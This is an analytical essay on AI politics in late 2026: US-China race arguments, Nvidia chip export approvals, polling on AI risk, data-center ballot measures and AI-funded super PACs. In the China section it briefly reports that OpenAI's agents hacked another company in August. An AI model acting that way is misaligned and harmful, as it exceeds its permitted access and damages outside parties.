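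**Does AI have a finish line?** Senator Tim Scott, who said little about AI when he ran for president in 2023, now chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He said "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" when he opened a hearing on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Trump's response to the hearing included the line "Whoever wins the SI Race, WINS!" (IBTimes UK, *Trump Mocks Elizabeth Warren's Ancestry Claims in 400-Word Rant*). SI, short for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general.

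AI clearly matters to national power, since a system that finds software flaws is useful to any army. But a technology can be important without giving one country a permanent lead. Electricity helped the countries that adopted it early, and the others then caught up. The main reason to think AI might be different is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. A country that was a few months ahead when this began might stay ahead for good. Some safety researchers fear this process most, so a politician who says the race will have a single winner is probably assuming the kind of AI that most needs caution. Trump expects a winner but has called an AI takeover a hoax. Both could be true if extremely powerful AI stays under human control, but he has not explained why it would.

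**How close is China?** Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. His source is Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which compared chatbots by which answers users preferred. The figures predate all of today's leading models, so they are a poor guide to the gap in December 2026. Users' preferences are also weak evidence of whether a model can break into a power grid.

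Even a current figure would not settle the argument. Supporters of speed would see a small gap as a reason to hurry, but Abiri thinks it is foolish to give up safeguards for an advantage that lasts only months.

Chips are better evidence, because American law keeps Nvidia's most advanced ones out of China. In late 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese buyers have the H200, which is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest line. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and received permission for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Alibaba probably would not have asked for so many if it could get enough good ones at home, so the controls probably hold Chinese developers back. But Scott cited reports that Chinese developers get around the controls by using advanced American chips remotely, through data centers in Singapore,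 Malaysia and Thailand.

The approved quantities are large enough to matter. Tencent received permission to buy 150,000 chips. A chip of this class does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all of them worked on one model at a third of their theoretical speed, they would reach the reporting threshold in Biden's order in

10²⁶ ÷ (150,000 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 3) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 23 days. That would not put Tencent level with American companies, which have more chips and newer ones, but it is a scale of training that Biden's officials thought worth watching in 2023.

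Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. As he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, and one review he cites found that the effects on competitiveness are generally small. This is weak evidence about AI, because a carmaker that has to fit a filter can sell much the same car a year later, while even a month's delay may matter to an AI company. Direct evidence on the effects of AI rules is scarce, partly because Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement after fifteen months.

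The cost also depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. A test that holds back each new model for two months, while the company carries on developing the next one, would reduce the lead to six months and leave it there. A rule that slowed all development by 10 percent would cost 2.4 months over two years, and would use up the whole lead in

8 ÷ 0.1 = 80 months,

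or nearly seven years. A complete halt would use it up in eight months unless China stopped too. The China objection is therefore serious against Bernie Sanders's pause and fairly weak against audits like those in Illinois.

Carelessness also causes delays. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents hacked another company, without being required to by a regulator. A rule that prevented the hack might have saved OpenAI time. Chinese companies are regulated too. Wasil and Durgin quote Chinese security requirements from 2024 that require providers to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row.

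A country that is ahead in AI could spend a few months on testing and keep its lead, if its leaders were willing to use the time that way. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If the United States treats every delay as stifling, it won't use even a lead of several years for safety testing.

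A lead in AI also does little good if dangerous abilities spread. Abiri expects them to, because AI is software, and he concludes that racing without safeguards would give adversaries tools for propaganda and biological weapons. But the spread of software also limits what American rules can do. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has urged countries to adopt open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. If a Chinese company published a model that could help someone design a virus, American rules could not undo its release. They would still reduce the danger from American models, but reducing the rest of the danger would require China's cooperation.

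### The Nvidia dispute

In 2024 Republicans accused Democrats of holding back American AI. Democrats rarely attacked Republicans on the issue, though Harris criticized Trump over chips in their debate. By December 2026 Democrats were leading the attack over China, and Republicans had split.

The main evidence is licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, released in November. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May the Commerce Department had approved 272,000 older-generation chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, soon withdrew that list, and restored them in June. In all, Commerce approved nearly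 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, on condition that the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

The review of buyers looks uneven. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, The New York Times visited the listed address of New Matrix, an approved buyer, and found an empty building.

Partisan accounts go beyond these findings. Think Big Picture (2026), a newsletter that follows the Democratic contenders, wrote that the administration had worked to transfer hundreds of thousands of the world's "second most powerful chips" to suppliers of China's military. The number is about right for approvals, not deliveries, and 122,000 of the 272,000 approved chips were for companies that were not formally on the list at the time. The H200 is also no longer the second most powerful chip.

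Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid a scandal that raised national security questions. He returned 11 days later at Trump's urging. While he was gone, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, including those the government had approved.

Huang still defends selling to China. He told lawmakers that there should be limits for national security, but that a complete ban would push China to build its own industry. He wants Chinese companies to depend on American technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects this argument. He wrote in January that China will build its own chip industry anyway and that sales only give it "a big boost" in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes both views and notes that Huang and Nvidia have a financial incentive to sell to China. Beijing restricted some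 H200 purchases this year, which supports Amodei's belief that its leaders do not intend to become dependent. Alibaba's huge request suggests that Chinese companies would accept some dependence if their government let them.

At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China through a smuggling chain of several companies, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Why Sen. Raphael Warnock told Nvidia's CEO to 'resign for good'*. Investigators are still looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying about chip diversion. He denied it, and the hearing did not establish that he or Nvidia had committed a crime.

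Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia, whom Fakti.bg describes as a possible presidential candidate, asked mostly about Nvidia's ties to Trump. According to CBS News' *Warnock, Trump trade words over Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate committee hearing*, he raised the company's $25 million donation for a White House ballroom and said Trump helps "his billionaire benefactors". Trump called his statements false and libelous. Senator Ruben Gallego accused Huang of putting the market ahead of national security. These attacks on favoritism do not by themselves show which chips either senator would let China buy.

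The administration has no single position on chips either. On 16 November Commerce tightened controls on chips bound for five countries, to stop Chinese companies from using them in overseas data centers. That same week, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested that the US might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that export controls were crucial to keeping America's lead, but he was talking about chipmaking machines, so the remark does not show that he opposes H200 sales.

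The dispute has changed how politicians talk about the AI race with China. Scott, a Republican, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Warren promised in the same hearing to fight for limits on AI development in the next Congress. Both used China to argue for more control of a technology company, whereas in 2025 competition with China had been the argument against state AI laws. But export rules cover chip sales, not AI models, so an American company could obey all of them and still train a model that nobody can control.

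### Would China be careful too?

The value of American caution depends partly on what China does. Suppose that unrestrained development in each country carries a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that hits both. If both race, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75 percent.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 10 percent if neither country takes effective precautions, 5 percent if only the United States does, and zero if both do. Acting alone would remove about half the danger but might cost the United States its lead. On these invented figures, someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be more than about a twentieth as bad as the catastrophe should want the United States to keep racing if China does, but should much prefer an agreement that both take precautions.

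Some Chinese scientists and officials take extreme risks seriously. In a paper collected by Wasil and Durgin, Peking University computer scientists argued that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, would be catastrophic by default. Under the 2024 security requirements, companies must treat with caution any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. Prominent Chinese scientists also joined Western colleagues in calling for "red lines" that would force developers to shut down a system that crossed them. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, so their collection cannot show how common such views are. They describe the Chinese scholars worried about human extinction as an influential minority.

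Chinese leaders also have a selfish reason to recommend caution, since a country that is behind gains when the country ahead slows down. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence than a Chinese decision to delay a model would be.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should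 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, three days after the new chip controls. Bessent said they had agreed that people should take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state news agency gave a broader account, in which Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report from that day, noted that the two sides had not yet settled the details of the alert channel.

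Rivalry did not stop the two governments from talking. China protested against the chip controls and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump. However, their agreements require little of either side. An alert channel does not slow AI development, and neither country can easily check whether a person approved the other's military decisions. A harder test would be an agreement that required both sides to give something up, such as delaying a model that fails a shared safety evaluation.

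### Evidence that would settle it

Better evidence could resolve much of this dispute:

- Independent testers could give the leading American and Chinese models the same tests every few months, including tests of hacking and biology. They could then estimate the gap in months, and see whether it grows after chip controls tighten.
- Auditors in Illinois and California could publish how long their audits delay each release. Delays of a few days would make it hard to argue that audits lose the race, but delays of several months would be a real cost.
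- Researchers could compare China's chip output in periods when it can and cannot buy American chips. If output grows equally fast in both, Huang's argument for selling fails.
- After the next serious AI incident, reporters could find out whether the government concerned used the alert channel, and how quickly.

This evidence would not settle the disagreement over how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to avoid Chinese dominance, which depends on values. Politicians who say that losing to China is not an option have not said how much risk they would accept.

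## Do voters care about AI risk?

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but few choose a candidate because of it. Polls in 2024 had already found that worry about AI was widespread but had little effect on how people voted. In the 2026 midterms, data centers became a campaign issue in several states, and voters limited them almost everywhere they had the chance. It is much harder to say whether AI changed who won.

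### Opinion: "too fast"

In late September 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI in the United States was developing too fast. About a quarter said the pace was right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. For the poll, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

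Other pollsters have found support for caution ranging from about half to 80 percent. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a Democrat who had just lost a race for Congress in New York. For Politico, the polling company Public First asked people in six countries about a pause. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports an older poll, and Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports another, done for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank.

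| Poll | Who answered, and when | What it asked, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| Bores's organization | 1,502 registered voters, September 2026 | Is AI moving too fast? | Half said yes |
| Politico and Public First | More than 2,000 people in each country, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause AI to reduce the risks, or continue for the benefits? | 45% to 51% for a pause, depending on the country |
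| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters, late September 2026 | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 carefully |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | 1,001 Americans, 2023 | Slow AI down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |

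Question wording probably explains much of the spread in the results. Almost anyone can endorse "careful" development, and the only alternative Fox offered was to race ahead. A pause means giving up benefits, so it is unsurprising that only about half supported one. More surprisingly, only 2 in 10 voters chose speed even though Fox mentioned China, the usual argument for it.

All four 2026 polls in the table were taken after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when public alarm may have been at its peak. But large majorities also favored caution in 2023 and 2025, so September's news did not create that opinion. The drop from 72 to 64 percent does not show that concern has fallen, because the two polls asked different questions.

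Republicans are more divided than Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. Public First found that 44 percent of 2024 Trump voters supported a pause and 40 percent supported continuing, which is nearly a tie given the subgroup's larger margin of error. Nearly half of Trump's voters also said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if that means taking risks.

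Regulation is also popular. In a 2026 national survey, 65 percent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. The publication Transformer headlined its own poll "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". But a president could back a slowdown by praising a voluntary accord or by enforcing a legal halt, and voters who want the first may not want the second.

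### Salience: eleventh of sixteen

The Pew Research Center has the best evidence on how much voters care about AI compared with other issues, because it asked about many issues in the same way. It surveyed registered voters from 28 September to 4 October, according to The Straits Times' *From affordability to AI, the Issues driving the US Midterms* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 84 percent called the economy very important to their vote and 44 percent said the same of AI, which ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. AI was very important to 54 percent of voters who supported Democratic candidates and 34 percent of those who supported Republicans.

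A figure of 44 percent sounds high, but voters could call as many issues very important as they liked. The percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter gave that rating to about

823 ÷ 100 ≈ 8 issues.

An issue of average weight would have scored 823 ÷ 16 ≈ 51 percent, which is more than AI did.

The same problem affects the most quoted number from Election Day. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults, which ran from the Thursday before the election to the Monday, 42 percent of registered voters said that limiting the construction of data centers for AI was "very important or the most important issue". Stokel-Walker cites this figure near the start of his guide. But *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) also gives the answers when the same poll asked for voters' top issue. Cost of living had 48 percent, democratic norms 26 and immigration 13. All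 other answers together could have had at most

100 − (48 + 26 + 13) = 13 percent.

Both results can be true because people could rate an issue highly on the first question without giving up anything else, but had to choose on the second. For comparison, 38 percent in the same poll gave the high rating to keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports.

Asking for a single top issue can also understate how much data centers matter to voters. Someone who is angry about a power bill and blames a data center for it would probably answer "cost of living". In *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (Zahn, 2026), 53 percent of House voters said they were very concerned about utility costs. Some of them may have been voting on data centers without the top-issue question showing it, though they would have been voting on prices more than on AI.

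In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about 6 in 10 said AI would do more to hurt society. Only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, while about 9 in 10 called the cost of living "crucial" or "major", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). A fairer comparison with that combined figure comes from the NBC News exit poll in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, where 23 percent called data centers crucial and another 33 percent called them a major factor, for a total of 56 percent.

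In the poll for Bores's organization, AI ranked last among the 13 issues voters said they cared about. Bores wants politicians to take AI seriously, so any bias in the poll would probably have moved AI up the list. That makes this one of the more believable findings.

### Which risk voters have in mind

Voters worry about nearly every AI risk that pollsters name. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half rated competing with China that highly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Because human control and worker protection drew about equal support, the poll cannot show whether people care more about catastrophic risk or near-term harm.

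Fears of catastrophe are common too. In Politico's poll, nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI if companies built it.

These answers are hard to reconcile with AI's place on Pew's list, since someone who expected a fair chance of extinction would presumably rank AI above gun policy. Some respondents may choose a strong answer to express dislike of AI. Others may believe the danger is real but think their vote can't affect it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Fortune that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also brought up the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

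Opposition to data centers comes mostly from more local concerns. In August 2026 a group of survey researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults about building data centers in their communities, and 65 percent were opposed. The researchers also asked people to explain their views in their own words. As TPM (2026) reports:

- 28 percent mentioned harm to the environment, such as the use of water;
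- 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, such as noise;
- 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry;
- 10 percent mentioned higher utility costs.

In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people, 77 percent were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive (Reuters 2026), while 10 percent in the poll above brought up that worry unprompted. The two polls had different samples and questions, but the gap still illustrates the difference between opinion and salience.

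Only 13 percent of the August sample raised AI or its makers, so a vote against a data center is weak evidence that somebody fears losing control of AI. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as for rising energy prices. Exit polls offer some support for this, since voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also opposed having a data center nearby. People may also leave out their deeper worries when a pollster asks about a data center. But Steinhauser's group campaigns on AI, and voters who mention water are most likely worried about water.

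Deepfakes remain a separate worry. After the midterms, Sacred Heart University and GreatBlue Research polled voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey. More than 7 in 10 were concerned about misleading AI-made political content, and over half believed they had seen political content that used AI, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026). The second figure leaves out any AI content that respondents did not recognize as AI. Republicans were slightly more concerned than Democrats, the reverse of the party difference on the pace of AI.

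### Did AI move votes in the midterms?

Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that, in TPM's words, "limited the construction of data centers". They included an outright ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. The count slightly overstates the number of data center limits because it includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage.

Ballot measures are better evidence of voters' opinions than polls, because the votes have consequences. They are less useful for measuring how much voters care about an issue. Somebody already in the voting booth can support a ban with no extra effort, however little they care. Organizers also tend to propose measures where they expect to win. And a measure lets people limit data centers without voting against the party that favors them, so a Republican in Ohio could support both the ban and the Republican candidate on the same ballot.

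According to an analysis of the August survey, the measures and the Democratic victories "are related". Among people who opposed local data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. The analysis suggests that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses.

A gap like that would appear even if data centers changed nobody's vote, because Democrats are more likely to oppose them. In the survey, 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans were opposed. Suppose, for illustration, that the country is 40 percent Democrats, 20 percent independents and 40 percent Republicans, that partisans always vote for their own party, and that independents split evenly. The election is then a tie, whatever people think of data centers. Opponents of data centers make up

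0.40 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.52 ≈ 0.65

of the public, the same as in the survey. Democratic candidates get 0.304 + 0.067 = 0.371 of that 0.65, or 57 percent of the opponents' votes, and Republicans get 43 percent. Opponents of data centers favor Democrats by about 15 points, and no one has switched.

The researchers knew this, and found that the link remained after they took partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics into account. That removes the simplest explanation but leaves at least two others:

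- **A shared cause.** People who were angry about prices or about Trump may have turned against both data centers and Republicans. The article does not list views of Trump or the economy among the things the researchers adjusted for.
- **The reverse order.** Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centers, so people who already planned to vote for them may have picked up the view from the candidate.

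The survey also took place in August, so it measured intentions and not votes.

Anger at Trump and prices was large enough to explain a Democratic victory by itself. About two-thirds of voters in the AP Voter Poll said Trump's policies had fueled inflation. About 4 in 10 said their vote for Congress was meant to express opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Democrats won Senate seats in states as Republican as South Carolina.

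CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in exit polls opposed having a data center in their community but still voted mainly for Republicans. CBS also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. This may be the same finding as NBC's 56 percent rather than independent confirmation, since news organizations often share exit poll data.

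The best evidence that the issue did matter comes from Republican politicians. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the party's Senate campaign committee had warned that data centers were an "anchor" around the neck of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had voted for tax breaks for their developers. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who made data centers central to his campaign. Texas Governor Greg Abbott promised in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing data center permits. Politicians who drop a position in an election year usually believe it is losing them votes, and they have private polls.

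They could also be wrong, and the Texas result fits either view. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said his permit pause was one "in name only". Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate, also changed his position on data centers and lost. Perhaps voters did not believe the two men, or perhaps both would have lost that year whatever they said about data centers.

A modest effect on the vote is plausible. If two voters in every hundred switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would move by four points, enough to decide a close race. A national survey of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, could easily miss a shift of that size. Researchers could learn more by checking whether Republicans lost more ground in precincts near a proposed data center than in similar precincts without one. The claim that AI helped elect the new Congress is a reasonable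 guess until someone does this.

### Which party, and what this means for 2028

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trust the Democratic Party more to handle it, 21 percent trust the Republican Party more, and 39 percent say that neither can do a good job. The two-point difference between the parties is within the margin of error. Only 31 percent approve of Trump on AI and 67 percent disapprove, but Democrats have gained little from this. Voters in the Fox News poll were also divided about who should oversee AI, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Presidential candidates who promise to take charge of AI therefore start with little public support for giving the president that job.

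The first people whom Democratic contenders have to persuade are primary voters, who seem more interested. Hart Research, a polling firm, surveyed 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in South Carolina, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia, from 26 October to 3 November. Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper that draws on an Axios report, gives the results:

- 91 percent said the party's presidential candidate should have a plan for AI policy;
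- 88 percent wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year in office;
- 83 percent said the candidate should refuse campaign money from AI companies;
- 76 percent wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI alongside the federal government.

Who Decides, a group that supports AI regulation, presented these results to Democratic officials, strategists, nonprofits and unions at a meeting in San Francisco on 7 November. An organizer told Axios that participants left convinced 2028 would be the "AI election". The sample of 3,011 is large for six states, and an advocacy group's involvement does not make the numbers false, but such groups have a reason to favor questions likely to get high scores and to publicize the ones that do. All four questions are easy to agree with, since few people would say that a candidate should have no plan. The reported results do not show whether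 these voters would pass over a candidate they liked who had no plan, or how they rank AI against health care. In Pew's survey, people who backed Democratic candidates put eight issues ahead of AI.

Harbath reports a similar result for the general public in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*. In that poll, 81 percent of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for both regulating AI and protecting jobs. Voters who care about only one of these issues would also say yes, so the question overstates support for each.

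McGuire, who called AI a nonfactor in 2024, still predicts that it will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He expects voters to care more once AI affects them personally, particularly when people lose their jobs. Data centers offer some support for this, because AI became a serious campaign issue where voters could see a construction site or a higher bill. But few voters have lost a job to AI so far, and his forecast depends on that changing within two years. Catastrophic risk is even harder to make personal. The public already believes in the danger to a surprising extent, but a candidate who wants votes for reducing it would have to convince people like Theusch that a president can do something about it.

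## Who pays to make AI an election issue

Two networks of political groups, both backed by AI money, opposed each other in the 2026 midterms, and both could spend on the presidential race. Leading the Future wants light regulation and gets its money mainly from technology investors and the president of OpenAI. Public First Action wants stricter rules, and its largest known donor is OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Smaller groups test messages for Democrats, and some wealthy donors want their own presidential candidate.

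### Leading the Future and Public First Action

Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, started in August 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces its model to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a huge fund to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish opponents. Such a fund can influence even candidates it never attacks, because a politician who fears millions of dollars in hostile ads may avoid the issue.

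The main donors to the super PAC network Leading the Future are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who supported repealing Biden's AI order in 2024. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts their total at $125 million. The network claimed more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee's federal filings show only about $76 million received by 14 October, with $23.8 million left, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site. Pledges and money held by affiliates may explain the gap. The whole network had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article.

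Leading the Future backs candidates who oppose a patchwork of state AI rules, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. The best argument for this position is that a company selling one model nationwide might otherwise have to follow fifty sets of rules. The group does accept some state laws, and it supported New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most powerful models, after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken the bill's reporting duties and penalties and bring it closer to California's law.

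Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, launched the rival network. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Both networks pass money to separate super PACs for each party:

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Super PAC, which must report its donors | Nonprofit, which need not name its donors |
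| Main known donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic, $40 million; its head, Dario Amodei, $1 million personally |
| Sent to its group for Democratic races | $20 million, to Think Big | $15.4 million, to Jobs and Democracy |
| Sent to its group for Republican races | $20 million, to American Mission | $7.9 million, to Defending Our Values |

Much of this money went to ads that never mentioned AI. Koltai found that Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's affiliates ran similar ads. Such ads can still win a politician's gratitude.

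Leading the Future's remaining $34 million is a modest sum for the 2028 presidential race. The group spent about $8 million against one House candidate in New York, so the money would pay for about four such campaigns, while a presidential primary runs through every state. The group's donors could easily give more. Public First Action's spokesman said in October that his group still wanted to support "strong advocates for AI regulation", a description that now fits several potential presidential candidates. He also claimed that Leading the Future's biggest backers were "walking away", but he works for its rival.

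### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who used to work for the data company Palantir, wrote the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for a tougher version of the act, according to an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the industry wanted to send the message that anyone who stood up to big AI companies was doomed.

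The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Sledge. Fortune (2026) counted $27 million, with $19 million for him and $8 million against. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported more than $29 million from AI and technology groups. The counts probably cover different groups.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow Democrat who won with 39 percent of the vote. Supporters of Bores describe the race as an industry crushing a critic, but on Fortune's figures his side outspent its opponents by

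19 ÷ 8 ≈ 2.4 to 1.

The race is therefore at least as strong evidence that $19 million in support could not elect him as that $8 million in opposition could defeat him. One crowded primary can't show how he would have done without any AI money. Lasher evidently thought voters disliked both sides. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

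Bores concluded that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and he has since started a group to influence his party's AI policy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) agreed that industry money had made AI more visible to voters and judged that candidates who favored safety rules were far from silenced.

Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's request for comment, so its conclusion has to be inferred from what it did next. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, thinks the companies had underestimated how much the public hates data centers and AI systems "that no one asked for". Another possible explanation, compatible with his, is that a group that wants allies in Congress gets more for its money in a safe seat, where the primary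 decides who wins and the winner may stay for decades.

*To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a New Republic article by a candidate for Congress, suggests that the industry's money explains why neither party has offered a serious AI strategy. That money may have encouraged silence for a while, but fear of it did not stop most of the potential Democratic presidential candidates from demanding action in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's warning.

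### Testing messages for Democrats

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group founded by Karthik Ganapathy and former Harris campaign official Rob Flaherty, spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation of AI. It is now putting an initial $1.1 million into research on how Democrats should talk to voters about AI before 2028, according to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. Maddie Kriger, who runs its programs, said the group also wanted to be ready for "more and worse AI incidents" in the next year.

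Flaherty argues that Trump has given Democrats the lead on AI. Public opinion had barely shifted toward them by late September, when the AP-NORC poll found the parties almost level on trust, with a larger group trusting neither. The research could help Democrats win over that group, but it could also lead them to avoid talking about catastrophic risk if, as seems likely, messages about power bills and jobs test better.

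Who Decides tries to influence the same people. In November it presented Democratic officials and strategists with the Hart Research poll, in which most of the likely primary voters wanted their nominee to refuse AI companies' money.

### The Democratic rule on outside ads

On 23 November 2026, the Democratic National Committee announced a Presidential Primary Fair Campaign Practices Pledge. Candidates must sign it to take part in the party's 12 debates, which will start in June 2027. Money from AI groups was one reason for the pledge. In April, the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats tackle outside groups flooding their primaries with campaign cash* (2026) reported that AI, pro-Israel and cryptocurrency groups were dominating the airwaves in the first midterm primaries.

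The rule bars campaigns from asking super PACs, or nonprofits of Public First Action's type, to spend money on their behalf. Moore (2026), in *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money*, explains what happens when such a group runs an ad anyway:

1. A campaign reports the ad to the DNC, which decides whether it violates the pledge.
2. If the ad promotes a candidate, that candidate must denounce it. If it attacks one, all of that candidate's Democratic rivals must denounce it.
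3. Anyone who misses the deadline is barred from debates until they comply.

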